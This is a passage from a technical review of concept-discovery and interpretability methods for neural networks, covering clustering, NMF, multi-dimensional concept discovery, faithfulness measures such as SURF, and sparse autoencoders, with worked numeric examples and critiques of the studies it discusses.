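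Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The recorded labels came mostly from a single radiologist, so the result suggests that a doctor and a model could do better together than either alone. But no doctors used the system in the experiment, and Koh and colleagues say that careful human studies are necessary. The simulated bird experts also never made mistakes, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants often missed concepts that were present.

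This defence also requires the scores to mean what their names suggest. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in joint training, replacing the predicted X-ray concepts with the true ones, as an expert might, slightly increased the model's error. Even when corrections work, experts can contest only the concepts on the list, so they need to know how much of the prediction comes from information outside that list.

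## Concepts discovered without labels and how much they recover

Discovery methods take their concepts from the network's activations instead of a list of names. What these concepts recover depends on how the method divides the activations, and partly on how one measures the result.

### Clustering and factorising a table of activations

The methods start from a table in which each row is a patch of an image and each column is a channel. A layer with 49 positions and 512 channels turns a thousand photographs into 49,000 rows of 512 numbers. A much smaller table is enough to show what the methods do:

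| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Road | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wheel on a road | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large wheel | 4 | 2 | 0 |

ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, uses image segments as its rows and puts each row into exactly one group. With two groups, the tightest grouping of this table puts the two wheel patches together and the wheel-on-road patch with the road patch. The second group's average, (1, 1.5, 2), is a mixture of road and wheel. Cutting images into segments reduces this problem because a good segment contains only one thing, but a clustering method cannot record that a patch contains two concepts.

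Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) does. As Kumar and Ahuja describe the two methods, ICE replaces ACE's clustering with NMF, and CRAFT applies NMF repeatedly through the network to split concepts into sub-concepts. NMF approximates the table A by a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

A ≈ U × W

Each row of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a patch contains. A common way to find them is to improve U and W in turn. For two concepts in the table above, the steps could be:

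1. Guess the concept vectors, for example (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
2. Keep the vectors fixed and find the best amounts. The four patches get (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 0). Channels 1 and 3 are now exact, but channel 2 is zero everywhere, so the squared error is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10.
3. Keep the amounts fixed and find the best vectors. One unit of either concept should add 0.5 to channel 2, so the vectors become (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1).
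4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Here the error is already zero. The wheel on a road, for example, is 2 × (1, 0.5, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.5, 1) = (2, 2, 2). Real tables are noisy and have far more rows, so the error never reaches zero and the result can depend on the initial guess.

PCA could also rebuild this table from two directions, but it would need negative numbers because its directions must be perpendicular. Two non-negative vectors can only be perpendicular if they have no channel in common, and wheels and roads both activate channel 2. According to Kumar and Ahuja, the developers of ICE found NMF concepts more interpretable than those from PCA or clustering. However, NMF cannot rebuild negative activations, which rules it out for many layers of vision transformers.

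A factorisation with zero reconstruction error can still return the wrong concepts. If we remove the plain road patch from the table, every remaining patch with a road also has a wheel. The original vectors for "wheel" and "road" still rebuild the table exactly, but so do (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which represent "wheel" and "wheel on a road".

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested several of these techniques on an artificial layer where they knew the right answer. They built 28 filters that respond to striped edges and differ in stripe width, angle, and whether the dark or the light side comes first. They fitted each technique to the layer's activations, generated images for points along each direction it found, and checked whether one of these three properties changed from image to image.

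Independent component analysis (ICA) found all three. PCA missed the angle, and NMF found none. Dey and colleagues suspect that PCA failed because its directions must be perpendicular, and NMF because its amounts cannot be negative. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, they expected seven properties based on earlier studies of its neurons. ICA found all seven and PCA found five. The researchers judged the images themselves, knowing what they were looking for, and they acknowledge this risk. The properties also vary continuously, and NMF is better suited to parts such as wheels, so the test doesn't show that NMF fails to find parts of objects.

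### Training concepts to be complete

None of these techniques uses the later part of the network. They preserve whatever varies most in the activations, even if it doesn't affect the decision. Yeh and colleagues instead search for concept vectors that maximize their completeness score.

Their method starts with random vectors and the small network ψ, which turns concept scores back into activations, and adjusts both to make the correct class more probable. On its own, this would favour any vectors that carry enough information, whether or not a person could recognise them. Yeh and colleagues therefore add two terms to the objective:

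- A reward for the average dot product between each concept vector and the K patches closest to it, so that every concept has clear examples.
- A penalty for the average dot product between different concept vectors, so that the concepts do not repeat each other.

They set K to half the average number of images per class. The method needs no concept labels, but unlike clustering, NMF and PCA, it uses class labels.

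The first experiment used artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours. Each shape was present in half of the images, independently of the others. The network had to predict 15 yes-or-no targets that depended only on the first five shapes. A good method should therefore return only these five.

Twenty people judged the results, eight per method. For each of the five concepts a method found, they saw the ten closest patches and chose the shape the patches had in common.

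| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Answers that matched the most common answer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Clustering of patches | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ACE, with patches | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ACE, with segments | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Picking five different shapes at random would give 1.7 relevant ones on average, so every method did better than chance. The last column suggests that the other methods failed even though their concepts were recognisable. People mostly agreed on what they saw, but it was an irrelevant shape or one that another concept already covered.

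This is good evidence that optimising completeness helps a method ignore what the network doesn't need. But the conditions were favourable, because the methods were set to find five concepts, the correct number, and the shapes occurred independently, unlike wheels and roads, which often appear together.

The second experiment used photographs of 50 kinds of animal and an Inception-V3 network that was 90% accurate. Yeh and colleagues searched for 70 concepts and removed near-duplicates, which left 53. Because the concepts were learned for all classes together, several classes could share one. One concept, whose closest patches showed oval heads with large, round, black eyes, was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Another, with more rectangular heads, was important for bobcats, lions and gorillas, among others. The published examples have particularly high dot products between the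 patches and the concept vector, so they probably look more coherent than the typical concept.

The method had the highest completeness of those compared, on both the shapes and the animals. This is expected, because it is the only one trained to maximise this score. Comparing it with the same method trained without the completeness objective is more informative. That version scored much lower, so the terms that make concepts coherent are evidently not enough to make them complete.

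The third experiment explained a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Each patch was a run of ten words. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, so predictions from the concepts alone were right about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 89% of the time. Two concepts were negative, with "worst" and "not" as their most frequent words, and two were mostly positive. With only two classes, a few phrases that separate praise from criticism can give high completeness. The result shows that little else is needed to predict the label, but it does not show how the network combines phrases to classify a review.

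To check that the concepts affect the predictions, Yeh and colleagues appended five phrases close to one concept to every test review. The average score for a positive review fell from 0.52 to 0.10 and 0.36 with phrases from the two negative concepts, and rose to 0.59 and 0.68 with phrases from the other two. Phrases such as "wasting my time with a comment but this movie" would lower the score from almost any working classifier, so the test would be more convincing if it also included equally negative phrases chosen without the concepts.

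The concept that lowered the score most had a smaller share of the completeness (0.280) than the other negative concept (0.306). Yeh and colleagues suggest that the concept with the larger share catches mildly negative reviews that the other misses. Ranking concepts by their influence on the output can therefore give a different order from ranking them by their contribution to completeness.

### Grouping activations into subspaces

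The methods so far give each concept one direction. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, allows each concept a subspace, and so needs a way to recognise that rows belong to the same subspace even when they are far apart. Five patches illustrate the problem. Three show wheels at different angles, and two show roads, one faint and one bright:

- Wheels: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0)
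- Roads: (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 5)

Ordinary clustering into two groups would put the bright road by itself and the faint road with the wheels, because the faint road is closer to them. MCD uses sparse subspace clustering, which ignores distance:

1. Write each row as a combination of as few other rows as possible. The third wheel is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and the bright road is 5 times the faint one. No wheel patch helps to build a road patch.
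2. Connect rows that appear in each other's combinations, and divide the resulting network of connections into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Here this gives the wheels and the roads.
3. Apply PCA to each group separately to find the directions it needs. A standard estimate of a group's dimension decides how many to keep, which is two for the wheels and one for the roads.

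MCD can then split a new patch into its concept parts. For a patch at (0.6, 0.8, 2), the wheel part is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the road part is (0, 0, 2). The length of each part measures how strongly its concept is present. Calculating this length at every position maps where the concept occurs, and the photographs where the part is longest serve as examples for naming the concept.

If the class weights are (3, 4, 1), the wheels contribute 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 to the class score and the road contributes 2. A wheel at another angle, (0.8, −0.6, 0), also has length 1 but contributes 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Two patches can therefore contain the same amount of a subspace concept and contribute differently, so naming the subspace "wheels" doesn't identify which wheels affect the score. This can't happen when a concept is a single direction, because its contribution at a linear last layer is then proportional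 to the amount present.

MCD needs fewer concepts than single-direction methods, but it may need more dimensions in total. Suppose that five 40-dimensional subspaces together cover half of the squared length of the class weights, and that PCA needs 150 directions to do the same. MCD would then use 200 dimensions, 50 more than PCA. In a layer with 2,048 channels, a random 200-dimensional subspace would cover about 10% of the squared length on average, so covering half would still be well above chance.

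Vielhaben and colleagues also test their ranking of concepts by deleting the concepts from the image. According to Kumar and Ahuja, the test paints over the regions of the most relevant concepts first and records how the network's accuracy changes. The results of such tests depend on what replaces the deleted regions, and they show whether the ranking is right, not whether the list of concepts is complete.

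### Principal components and neurons in AlexNet

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (journal version 2025) is the most direct test of whether discovered directions explain a layer better than its neurons do. It compares the neurons of AlexNet with the principal components of the same layers, using two measures of completeness and one of interpretability. An earlier version was part of a thesis by Dey (2021), one of the paper's authors, titled *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*.

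One measure of completeness is the proportion of the activations' variance that a set of directions accounts for. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, whereas it takes 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 neurons to do the same. It never takes more principal components than neurons, because the components are by definition the directions that account for the most variance. But the two numbers would be close if the neurons varied independently and by similar amounts, so the size of the gap shows that many neurons in this layer vary together.

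Because variance doesn't show which directions affect the model's decision, the study also removed directions from a layer one after another and measured how fast ImageNet accuracy fell. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

This result partly repeats the first one, because removing 42 components from the first fully connected layer eliminates 80% of its variance, while removing 42 neurons eliminates far less. Eliminating the same amount of variance in both cases would show whether components matter more to the network for any other reason.

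To compare how interpretable components and neurons are, 22 people judged series of image patches arranged along one or the other. The patches came from real photographs and were chosen because their activations were closest to evenly spaced points on that axis. Participants saw each series in the right order and shuffled, and had to pick the version with a coherent transition. Someone who cannot tell the two apart has not understood what changes along the axis. On average, participants did better with the components than with the neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

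The task tests whether people can see an order in the patches, which is a weaker test than asking them to name a concept. A gradual change from dark to bright patches, or from close-ups to landscapes, would be easy to recognise but might reveal little about how the network identifies a dog. The method of choosing patches may also favour the components over single neurons. Neurons in this layer tend to be active together, so no real photograph produces activations like a point where one neuron is high and all the others are zero, and even the closest patches may fit that point badly. Showing the images that activate a neuron most would avoid this problem.

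*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* makes a general claim in its title, but its measurements all come from AlexNet, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other networks. AlexNet dates from 2012, and its large fully connected layers, where some of the biggest differences appeared, are absent from most later image classifiers. The abstract is narrower than the title and makes its recommendation for "networks like AlexNet". The study's website also shows principal components for two ResNets and a vision transformer, but without the measurements made on AlexNet.

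*Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* provides some evidence from a second network. It tracked the neurons and principal components of ResNet-50 models during training on ImageNet. The principal components emerged in a clear order, with the highest-variance ones appearing early. This suggests that the components reflect something about how the network learns, but it doesn't show whether people can interpret them.

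Zhou and colleagues' rotation experiment doesn't contradict the AlexNet study, because it compared AlexNet's channels only with random directions, not principal components. Dey and colleagues' test on artificial filters is a better reason for caution about PCA, which missed one of only three properties there. The AlexNet study gives good reasons not to treat neurons as the default, but much weaker reasons to think principal components are the right replacement.

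### A test that uses only what the reader sees

The completeness measures above use a calculation to get from the concepts to the output. Yeh and colleagues learn this calculation, while ICE's evaluation rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the rest of the network. Kumar and Ahuja object that a reader does neither. The reader sees some concepts and an importance score for each, and has to work out the prediction from these. A surrogate, the function that makes this prediction for the reader, should therefore be as simple as possible and use everything the explanation contains.

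Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum:

predicted class score = Σ (importance of the concept × amount of the concept)

The earlier photograph has activations (2, 1), and the "vehicle" weights are (3, 4). An explanation with the single concept vector (0.6, 0.8) and an importance of 5 gives 5 × 2 = 10, which is correct. With an importance of 2, it gives 2 × 2 = 4, so SURF measures an error of 6. A method that only rebuilds the activations would not detect this error because it never uses the importance.

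SURF uses two error measures to compare the predicted and actual outputs for all classes, not just the top one. The first is the average absolute difference between the class scores. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1.

A measure of faithfulness can't be tested against a known right answer, so Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose order of quality they knew. The perfect explanation takes its concept vectors from the weights of the network's last layer, one per class, and uses the length of each weight vector as that concept's importance. A worse explanation replaces the importances with random ones, and the worst also replaces the concept vectors with random ones. The network was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the roughly one hundred kinds of object in the Caltech-101 dataset. The table shows how often the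 surrogate's top class matched the network's.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, trained to predict the class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Yeh and colleagues, trained to match the scores | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

SURF is the only measure that gets worse at each step. With random importances, the top class was still nearly always right, but the error in the probabilities rose from 0 to 0.86.

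### What the random explanations show

In the first row, random explanations scored 97.6% and perfect ones only 9%. This reversal depends on how ψ was trained. The version in the second row, which was trained to match the scores, gave about 6% in every case. It does not score random explanations above perfect ones, but it is no more useful, because it cannot distinguish between them.

The two numbers in the first row have different causes. The 97.6% is to be expected from a measure of information. Photographs of the same class may lie so close together in this layer that even their position along a random direction identifies the class, and a flexible ψ can then learn which positions belong to which class. Its class scores were off by 168 points on average, compared with 3.2 for SURF on the same random explanations, so ψ could predict the top class without reproducing the network's output.

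The score is only 9% because training failed to find a suitable ψ, not because information is missing, since the perfect concept scores determine every class score. Yeh and colleagues' definition would give a different result because it uses the best possible ψ, and a suitable one exists. Suppose there are two classes with weights (3, 4) and (0, 1), which have lengths 5 and 1. For the photograph at (2, 1), the class scores are 10 and 1 and the concept scores are 2 and 1. If ψ turns any concept score s into the activations s × (1/3, 1), the first class gets 2 × (3 × 1/3 + 4 × 1) = 10 and the second gets 1 × 1 = 1, which match the class scores. Similar activations exist for any number of classes as long as no class's weights are a combination of the others'.

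Kumar and Ahuja's version of the test also differs from the original in predicting each class's score from only that class's own concepts, whereas Yeh and colleagues give ψ all the concept scores. This restriction makes prediction harder and may have contributed to the failure.

The experiment shows that the older score can be badly wrong in practice when training goes badly, but it doesn't refute the score as a definition of how much information a set of concepts contains. It also confirms that meaningless concepts can score highly, which is easy to forget when a paper reports a completeness of 0.97 next to attractive example images. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, the evidence that the concepts were meaningful came from the people who looked at the shapes rather than from the score.

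### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts or subspaces per class. CDISCO finds directions with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD designed to be easier to read. The last row repeats the random explanations from the earlier check.

| Method | Average error in class scores | Error in probabilities | Same top class | Rank correlation of class scores |
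|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.63 | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.88 | 90.6% | 0.07 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 3.28 | 0.88 | 6.3% | 0.01 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.43 | 99.4% | 0.15 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.38 | 99.7% | 0.15 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.20 | 99.2% | 0.37 |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.88 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Four of the seven methods did no better than random explanations when measured by the error in class scores. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network.

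Some of this error may come from the scale of the importances. Suppose a network gives two classes scores of 10 and 4, and an explanation gives them 1 and 0.4. The proportions are right, but the average error in the scores is 6.3, and the probability of the first class drops from 99.8% to 65%. Most of these methods were designed to rank concepts, not to supply weights for a sum. The importances of Yeh and colleagues, for example, are shares of an accuracy, so there is no reason to expect a class score from multiplying them by concept scores.

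The rank correlation was also low for every method. Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change it, so scale cannot fully explain the results. If a method's scores look like contributions but do not behave like them, that is a fair criticism of the explanation, even if the concepts themselves are good.

A more basic cause is that most of these methods fit the concepts for a class only to photographs of that class. In the NMF example, the concept vectors for vehicles were (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1). A patch of fur that activates only channel 2, at (0, 3, 0), is best approximated by one unit of each, so the explanation lists a wheel and a road in a photograph of a dog. This would explain why ICE, CRAFT and MCD nearly always get the top class right but the other classes wrong. Such an explanation may adequately explain why a photograph was classified as a vehicle, but not why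 it was classified as a vehicle rather than a tractor.

MCD has an error of 2.60 because SURF excludes the leftover part of the class score. MCD and HU-MCD still did better than the single-direction methods with the same number of concepts per class. However, each MCD or HU-MCD concept can use many dimensions, so the comparison has the same bias as the one by Vielhaben and colleagues.

The ranking of the methods varied by task. For a MobileNetV2 predicting attributes of faces, MCD had the lowest error in the scores, at 2.83 compared with 3.16 for the sparse autoencoder, and predicted 96.6% of the attributes correctly, compared with 81.9%. On a third task, estimating age with a vision transformer, only two methods could be compared. The sparse autoencoder was wrong by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO by 33 years. ICE and CRAFT could not handle the negative activations, and Kumar and Ahuja describe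 MCD as incompatible with vision transformers, although Vielhaben and colleagues use it to explain one.

Adding concepts per class did not reliably help in Kumar and Ahuja's experiments. CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and the method of Yeh and colleagues improved slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, with diminishing gains, and MCD overtook HU-MCD as the number of concepts grew. It is better to choose the number of concepts by where the gains level off than to use the fixed values from earlier work, such as 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT.

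These results are all for the last layer, where the network itself computes a weighted sum. SURF is not a fair test of explanations of earlier layers, because a weighted sum would fail there even if the concepts were exactly right.

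## Sparse autoencoders compared with neurons

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) came closest to matching an image classifier's class scores among the seven discovery methods that Kumar and Ahuja tested. Researchers also use SAEs widely on language models, as an alternative to single neurons, which are often polysemantic. But an SAE only approximates a layer's activations, which the layer's own neurons describe exactly. The case for SAEs therefore depends on whether an explanation needs fewer SAE directions than neurons, or whether people understand the directions better.

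### Encoder, decoder and dictionary

An SAE rebuilds each list of activations from a few directions, which come from a long list called a dictionary. The dictionary usually has more directions than the layer has neurons, to allow for superposition. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe two steps, which in the notation used so far are

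s = σ(W₁z + b₁)

ẑ = W₂s + b₂

The encoder turns the activations z into scores s. The function σ makes most scores zero and prevents negative ones. The decoder multiplies each direction (a column of W₂) by its score, then adds the results and a constant to get the rebuilt activations ẑ. Each direction and its score make up one SAE unit.

Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

loss = |z − ẑ|² + λ × (s₁ + s₂ + …)

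The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes scores towards zero. A larger λ leaves fewer units active but makes the reconstruction worse.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for wheels, (0, 1) for roads and (0.6, 0.8) for trees. A photograph has the activations (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild them exactly from 3 units of wheels and 4 of roads, or from 5 units of trees. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for wheels and roads but only 0.5 for trees, so training favours trees. Trees are the right explanation if few concepts are usually present at once. But if the photograph shows wheels on a road, the explanation is wrong even though the reconstruction error is zero.

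The penalty also makes scores too small. A score of 4.95 for trees gives a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, so its total loss is slightly lower than that of the correct score, 5. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest scores. If the encoder takes the dot product of (3, 4) with each direction, the scores are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the 5 for trees remains, and the decoder returns (3, 4).

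The method works the same way for images. *From What to How* (2025) applies top-k SAEs to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It writes each list of activations as a weighted sum of directions, plus a constant and an error term for whatever the SAE does not reconstruct.

### How much of the model survives

Reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether the lost part mattered to the model. Researchers therefore also replace the original activations with the rebuilt ones, let the rest of the model run, and measure how much worse its predictions become. For a language model, this usually means the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The share of the loss recovered is

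(loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activations) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "loss with zeros" means that zeros replace the whole layer's activations. Some researchers replace them with their averages instead. The table gives some of Leask and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small and for Gemma 2 2B, a newer and larger language model.

| Model | Directions in the dictionary | Average active units | Squared error | Loss recovered, compared with zeros | Loss recovered, compared with averages |
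|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-2 small | 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 43.4 | 1.72 | 98.3% | 98.0% |

An SAE can recover 98% of the loss and still make the model noticeably worse, because the comparison is with a badly damaged model. Suppose the original loss is 3, the loss with activations set to zero is 13, and the loss with rebuilt activations is 3.2. The SAE then recovers 98% of the loss, but the increase of 0.2 lowers the model's typical probability for the correct token by 18%. Like Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, the measure also compares predictions with the correct answers rather than with the original model's predictions.

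Doubling the size of a dictionary helps less as the dictionary grows. In GPT-2 small, doubling it from 768 to 1,536 directions reduced the squared error by 18%, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced the error by only 6%.

The choice of measure matters for image classifiers too. In Kumar and Ahuja's test, the SAE explanations nearly always gave the network's top class but matched its scores across all classes much less closely. However, that test was harder than passing rebuilt activations through the model.

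### Dark matter

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), studies the part of model activations that SAEs fail to explain. Earlier work by Gao and colleagues had suggested that this error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow, in which case larger dictionaries alone would never remove it.

Engels and colleagues collected about 247,000 lists of activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. They fitted a linear formula that predicts an SAE's error from the original activations, then tested it on activations not used for fitting. The formula explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar formula for the size of the error usually explained 70% to 95%, so the errors have a lot of structure. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

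An error can be predictable because the dictionary is missing a direction, as the two-neuron example shows. If the dictionary contains only the direction for wheels, the error for any photograph is neuron 2's contribution. At (5, 1) the error is (0, 1), and at (5, 3) it is (0, 3). A linear formula predicts this error perfectly, and adding the direction for roads removes it.

With all three directions and k = 1, the error is harder to predict. Photographs at (5, 0) and (0, 5) have no error. At (5, 1), the SAE keeps only wheels and the error is (0, 1), while at (1, 5) it keeps only roads and the error is (1, 0). A weighted sum of the activations plus a constant cannot give all four errors, because the error depends on which score is largest.

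In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linearly predictable part of the SAE error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant among SAEs with similar numbers of active units. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part includes concepts the SAE has not yet learned, and that the nonlinear part may be something SAEs of this kind cannot learn.

To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and automatic descriptions of its units were about 5 percentage points more accurate. These differences support the distinction but are too small to show that the two parts differ entirely in kind.

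Each part, including the nonlinear one, increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. Replacing the encoder with a slower but more accurate procedure for choosing the scores reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs need to improve in ways other than size.

### Error terms in circuit graphs

The unexplained part becomes a practical problem when researchers trace circuits, which are small parts of a model that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. In language models, much of the computation happens in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's activations separately. According to *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), circuits are hard to trace through an MLP using SAE directions, because each direction combines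 very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using a wide layer in which only a few units are active.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose units can contribute to the outputs of several layers. They then draw a graph of how the active units affect one another and the answer. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two kinds of replacement model. A full replacement model uses only the transcoder's predictions, so its answers may differ from the original model's. A local replacement model adds the prediction error back at each layer, which preserves the original MLP outputs for the prompt under study.

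Adding back the error makes the graph exact but leaves part of the explanation uninterpretable. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for drawing these graphs, includes "error nodes" alongside the transcoder units and input tokens. For the earlier photograph at (5, 1), with "vehicle" weights of (3, 4), the wheels unit contributes 15 of the 19 points and the error contributes 4. The contributions add up to the full score, as attribution completeness requires, but no named concept explains about a fifth of it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post, argues that error nodes carry a "non-trivial share of causal influence", especially for complex or unusual prompts. The share of the answer that passes through the error nodes should therefore be reported with the graph.

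### Dictionaries that split and merge concepts

Even an SAE without error might not show the concepts the model uses. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique, complete list of concepts that cannot be divided further. They tested this by moving units between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

Small SAEs miss some concepts entirely. If adding a unit from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the unit carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If the reconstruction gets worse, the two SAEs overlap and the same information is counted twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted most units by how closely their directions matched. Of the 1,536 units in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On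 inputs that activated this unit, the smaller SAE's squared error was 22% higher than on other inputs, compared with 13% higher for the larger SAE.

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts that smaller ones keep together. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, for example, a unit for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) split into three in a larger SAE, including one for the letters and one for the digits.

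A larger dictionary can also merge concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six directions can represent a blue square with two active units, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine directions can give every combination its own unit, so that only "blue square" is active. The sparsity penalty is lower for this representation, just as it was lower for 5 units of trees than for 3 of wheels and 4 of roads. In that example, the direction labelled "trees" could equally well stand for "wheels on a road".

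Leask and colleagues looked for such mixtures by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 new directions and used about four of them to rebuild each original direction. A unit for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a unit's parts, a language model picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

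This is good evidence that some SAE units are combinations. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts may leave out much of what distinguishes one unit from another. The study also covers only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues still consider SAEs useful, but recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

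### Readable directions in random networks

If SAE units reveal what a model has learned, they should be less readable in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions with random weights. In one of these versions, the random weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones.

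The readability test used another language model, which wrote a description of each unit from texts that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the unit. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. In a control that gave each token new random input values every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

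A likely reason is that a random network still processes each token consistently. If the word "wheel" always enters with the same values, the activations contain a recognisable trace of it, and an SAE can find a direction for that trace. Describing the SAE unit as "the word wheel" is then accurate, even though the network was never trained. This fits Wilam's finding that linear classifiers can recover concepts from an untrained model.

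In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, whereas most units in random models continued to respond to one or a few tokens. Other studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks, including Bricken and colleagues' study of one-layer language models and Karvonen and colleagues' study of models trained on chess games.

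The experiment therefore shows that a high readability score is not enough to establish that a unit reflects something the model learned. This is also true of neurons, since a neuron in a random network can respond consistently to a word. The experiment doesn't rule out that SAEs find something real in trained models.

### Concepts that form curves

An SAE gives each unit one direction, but some concepts vary along a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such curves in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. For example, the days of the week formed a loop, while colours formed a bowl-like surface on which hue and lightness varied. ("Manifold" is the mathematical term for such curves and surfaces.)

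Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways in which an SAE can represent a curved concept. The earlier circle of wheels, where a wheel at angle θ lies at (cos θ, sin θ), illustrates both:

- In "capture", the same few units represent the whole curve. If the decoder's constant is (−1, −1), two units with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild every wheel. Their scores are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative and together give the angle.
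- In "tiling", different units cover different parts of the curve. Twelve directions spaced 30° apart can rebuild every wheel with one active unit and an error of at most 0.26. Someone reading the dictionary would see twelve separate concepts.

In tests on artificial data, where each input mixed a few known shapes, capture worked best when about four units were active at a time. With fewer active units, the SAE split the shapes among unrelated units. With more, many redundant units were active for each point and individual units became less specific, which Bhalla and colleagues call "dilution". They report that SAEs trained on real models also mix capture and tiling in a fragmented way.

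They use these findings to answer criticism of SAEs. Two training runs may produce different dictionaries because there are many equally good ways to tile the same curve. A single unit may be hard to describe because it covers only a small part of a concept. They therefore attribute many negative results to reading SAE units one at a time rather than to a failure of the SAEs.

This is a plausible explanation for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature or viewing angle. It is less convincing for Leask and colleagues' examples, since it is not obvious that "make sure" or "Albert Einstein" lies on a curve. The defence also implies that a single SAE unit is often not the right unit of explanation. Bhalla and colleagues try to recover the curves by looking for units that are often active together or exclude one another. This worked on the artificial data, but they warn that it is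 unreliable when units respond to a mixture of concepts, as they often do in real models.

### Concepts as several active units

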